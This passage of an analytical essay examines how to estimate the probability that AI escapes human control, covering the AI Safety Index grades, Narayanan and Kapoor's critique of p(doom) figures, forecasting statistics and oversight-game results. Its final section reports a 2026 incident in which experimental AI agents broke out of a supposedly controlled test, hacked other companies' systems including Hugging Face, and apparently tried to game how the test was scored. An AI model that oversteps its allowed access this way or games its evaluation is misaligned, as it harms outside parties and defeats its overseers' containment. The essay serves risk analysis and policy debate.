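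In July 2026, seven outside experts, including Russell, graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The companies did worst on existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six an F. The institute reports that the companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds. It advises Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable. In the previous edition, the institute complained that company leaders were talking more frankly about existential risk, but that this had not led to quantitative safety plans.

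The index's key findings mention no company that has calculated its chance of losing control. The blogger gcoleman86 (2026), in *The Comet is Visible and Almost Nobody is Looking Up*, says that no AI company has published a Compton constant. A company might still have an internal estimate, because the panel relied mainly on public information and on a survey that only five of the nine companies answered. The institute is also not a neutral judge, since Tegmark chairs it and, according to Axios in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), it has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk.

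The lack of numbers matters most for decisions about when to pause AI development. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing the development of the most advanced AI if their competitors do the same. According to the Future of Life Institute, neither company's proposal defines what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own. An agreed limit on the Compton constant could serve as a trigger, but only if the companies also agreed on how to calculate it. Otherwise, a company that wanted to continue could choose assumptions that kept its figure below the limit.

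Researchers are at least treating the calculation as a research problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists loss-of-control risk assessment as a separate priority.

### Three ways to justify a probability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should ignore such numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom has to give reasons the public can examine, and that a number has no authority by itself. They know of only three ways a forecaster could persuade a sceptic, and they reject all three for existential risk from AI.

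Forecasters can estimate a probability by counting similar past cases, which statisticians call a reference class. Insurers, for example, estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of comparable drivers. Choosing the class always involves judgement, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only 20 per cent or so. For human extinction from AI, people have tried using the extinctions of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor say none of these shows how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

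A forecaster can also calculate the risk from a theory, as scientists do for asteroids. They can extrapolate how often large impacts happen from the thousands of small ones they have observed. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact must be to raise enough dust to ruin farming worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI systems escape control.

That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which varies widely between people. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events, estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and tried to persuade one another.

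| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

Few of them changed their minds, even though the organisers paid for successful persuasion. Tegmark's figure of 90 per cent is far above both ranges, although it concerns a different event.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. One common scoring rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, which encourages unsure forecasters to give higher estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor don't examine reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions.

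This argument is much stronger against p(doom) than against the calculation Tegmark wants. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to companies using forecasts for their own decisions, and Tegmark addressed his demand to companies. A company that calculated the risk and then delayed a release would impose nothing on the public. The argument does apply to Tegmark's further hope that agreement among companies would create the political will for global rules.

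### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

In *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), a podcast episode released a week after the essay, the host of Doom Debates called the essay a misunderstanding of the basics of Bayesian epistemology. On the Bayesian view, a probability expresses how strongly someone believes something, so people can assign one to any event, including an event that can happen only once. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept this, but they object that people have too little evidence about AI for their degrees of belief to mean much to anyone else.

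More seriously, a commenter on the essay pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident of their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it. They recommend policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The commenter asked whether policies should also do more good than harm if the risk is high. A government that adopted only policies that are worthwhile when the risk is negligible would in practice be acting as though the risk were small.

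They also mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, once described herself as an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 per cent, which bewildered experts. They take this as evidence that numbers don't communicate risk well. The example could equally support the opposite conclusion, because without the number nobody would have discovered how differently Khan and the experts used the word "optimist".

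Another commenter asked what the probability assumes people will do. The risk from an asteroid has a natural baseline, the chance of an impact if nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because developers make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful, and the commenter thought this made the probabilities useless. The oversight model from 2025 avoids much of the problem, since each of its results applies to a stated game, gap in ability and number of steps. A developer can use it to compare two methods of oversight. If the games exaggerate the chance of escape equally for both, the ranking will still be right.

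### Whether forecasters' records help

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record is very little evidence of how well they judge rare events, so it is a weak reason to trust an estimate they can't explain. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 per cent. The two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts before the better forecaster had a 95 per cent chance of the higher score. Under another rule, it would take about a trillion.

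Those numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects their scores separately. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out. Suppose every question concerned an event with a true probability below $\epsilon$, which here is 1 per cent. The better forecaster would gain an average of about $\epsilon/4$ per question under the logarithmic rule, and the variance of that gain would also be about $\epsilon/4$. The number of questions needed would then be roughly

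$$N \approx \frac{1.645^2 \times \epsilon/4}{(\epsilon/4)^2} \approx \frac{10.8}{\epsilon} \approx 1{,}100,$$

where 1.645 is the standard figure for 95 per cent confidence. A forecasting site could collect a thousand such questions, so people could in principle detect a habit of exaggerating small risks.

Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a good record on ordinary rare events may be little evidence of skill at predicting superintelligence, just as predicting elections well doesn't show that someone can predict whether aliens will land. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that probabilities make it possible to see who consistently predicts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour forecasting AI milestones, so the two sides partly agree.

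The oversight model can produce checkable forecasts. Before training its next AI system, a developer could use the fitted lines to predict how often that system would beat today's overseers in a given contest, then run the contest and compare. A few bad predictions would show that the lines don't hold even for the next system, though several good ones in a row would not prove that they extend to superintelligence.

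### Adding the chance that the argument is wrong

A calculation can also be wrong because of a mistake that its authors haven't noticed. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explained in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) how to allow for this. If $X$ is the catastrophe and $A$ means that the argument behind the calculation is sound, then

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A).$$

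Suppose a calculation puts the risk at one in a million, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument behind it is flawed, in which case the risk is one in ten. The possibility of a flaw adds one in 10,000 to the total risk, making it about a hundred times what the calculation gives. A more precise calculation that gave one in a billion would hardly change the total, but having other people check the argument might change it a great deal.

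The United States discovered an error of this kind on 1 March 1954, during the Castle Bravo test of a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. The bomb's designers expected an explosion of about six megatons and got 15. They had assumed that lithium-7, which made up most of the bomb's lithium, would contribute almost nothing, but fast neutrons broke it apart and produced tritium, which fed the explosion. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. The earlier calculation about igniting the atmosphere was less vulnerable to such errors because the physicists had assumed that nitrogen would react as readily as it possibly could.

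The formula makes Russell's limit look extremely demanding. If a flawed argument would again mean a risk of one in ten, a company could claim a risk of one in a hundred million only if the chance of a flaw was below one in ten million. It is hard to see how anyone could show that for the first argument of its kind. Airliner designers make similarly strong claims, but millions of flights a year test their reasoning. A machine-checked proof would remove most of the risk of a reasoning mistake, but a proof about the wrong world model would be as misleading as the figure for Castle Bravo.

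For the 2025 games, the second term matters even more. Suppose there is a one in five chance that the failure rate of about 90 per cent in three of the games applies to real superintelligence. Suppose also that, setting the games aside, one expert would put the risk at 0.1 per cent and another at 50 per cent. Giving the games' failure rate a weight of one fifth and each expert's own estimate a weight of four fifths puts the risk at about 18 per cent for the first expert and 58 per cent for the second. The games should worry the first expert considerably, but the two estimates would still differ by a factor of about three, mostly because of what the experts believed beforehand.

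Narayanan and Kapoor quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom making a similar point about errors in risk assessments. They conclude that anyone who follows his advice will end up with a guess, since no model can estimate the chance that it is wrong. That goes a little too far, because past calculations provide a reference class, and people can count how often published results or engineers' predictions have turned out to be mistaken. This gives only a rough figure, and a less reliable one for a subject as new as superintelligence, but it is better than assuming there is no chance of error.

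### Deciding with estimates that differ a hundredfold

An average can hide how uncertain an estimate is. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay written for a prize competition, Bates calculated a best estimate of 1.6 per cent for the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI. But he warned that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, and preferred to show the whole range of possible values.

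Suppose that a catastrophe requires two things to go wrong, and that people think the probability of each is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 50 per cent. Multiplying the two probabilities gives three possible values for the overall risk: 25 per cent (a one-in-four chance), 0.5 per cent (one in two) and 0.01 per cent (one in four). The average is 6.5 per cent, but there is a three-in-four chance that the risk is no more than 0.5 per cent.

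The average and the range of estimates are useful for different decisions. Someone who must decide today whether to go ahead, with no chance to learn more, should treat the chance of catastrophe as 6.5 per cent. Someone who can wait has a good reason to find out which of the three values is correct, because a risk of 25 per cent and one of 0.01 per cent call for very different actions. A wide range of estimates is therefore a stronger argument for research and delay than the average alone, but a weaker one for any permanent rule.

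Narayanan and Kapoor warn that this kind of reasoning can justify almost anything, because if extinction is bad enough, even a tiny probability of it outweighs every other concern. They compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of eternal punishment makes it rational to believe in God. A limit like those for aircraft and reactors avoids this problem because it sets an acceptable risk without requiring anyone to put a value on every life that might ever exist, though people still need an estimate to compare with the limit.

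### What the incidents of 2026 add

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that experimental AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems during a supposedly controlled test. Tegmark told the news programme Democracy Now that people were now dealing with AI systems that have their own goals and can pursue them in the world. In August, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack on one of the companies, Hugging Face. METR found that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored.

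The chance of losing control can be written as a product:

$$P(\text{loss}) = P(\text{oversteps}) \times P(\text{gets out} \mid \text{oversteps}) \times P(\text{unrecoverable} \mid \text{gets out}).$$

The incident shows that the first two factors are not negligible for current systems, but it does not give a value for either. The share of agents that joined, 58 per cent, is not a reliable estimate because the agents were exchanging messages, which made this closer to one event than to 700 independent ones. Calculating a rate would also require the number of similar tests in which nothing went wrong, and outsiders learn only about the incidents that a company notices and discloses.

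The third factor matters most, and the incident provides the least evidence about it. OpenAI contained its agents, so people did recover. But if the true chance of failing to recover were as high as 45 per cent, people would still recover from five independent incidents in a row about one time in 20 ($0.55^5 \approx 0.05$), so such a record couldn't confidently rule out a chance that high. Even a hundred recoveries would be evidence only about systems that people can still outwit. A more capable system might be better at hiding what it had done, and it might have more reason to hide it if it were pursuing something other than a good score.

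People can learn more from such incidents about how often developers are wrong when they believe a system is contained. That rate is one of the inputs to the formula of Ord and colleagues, and estimating it doesn't require a theory of superintelligence. If a company had run 1,000 tests in environments it considered sealed, and agents had escaped in two of them, the chance that its next assurance was wrong would be roughly one in 500 for similar systems. Companies could publish those counts now, including the tests in which no agent escaped.
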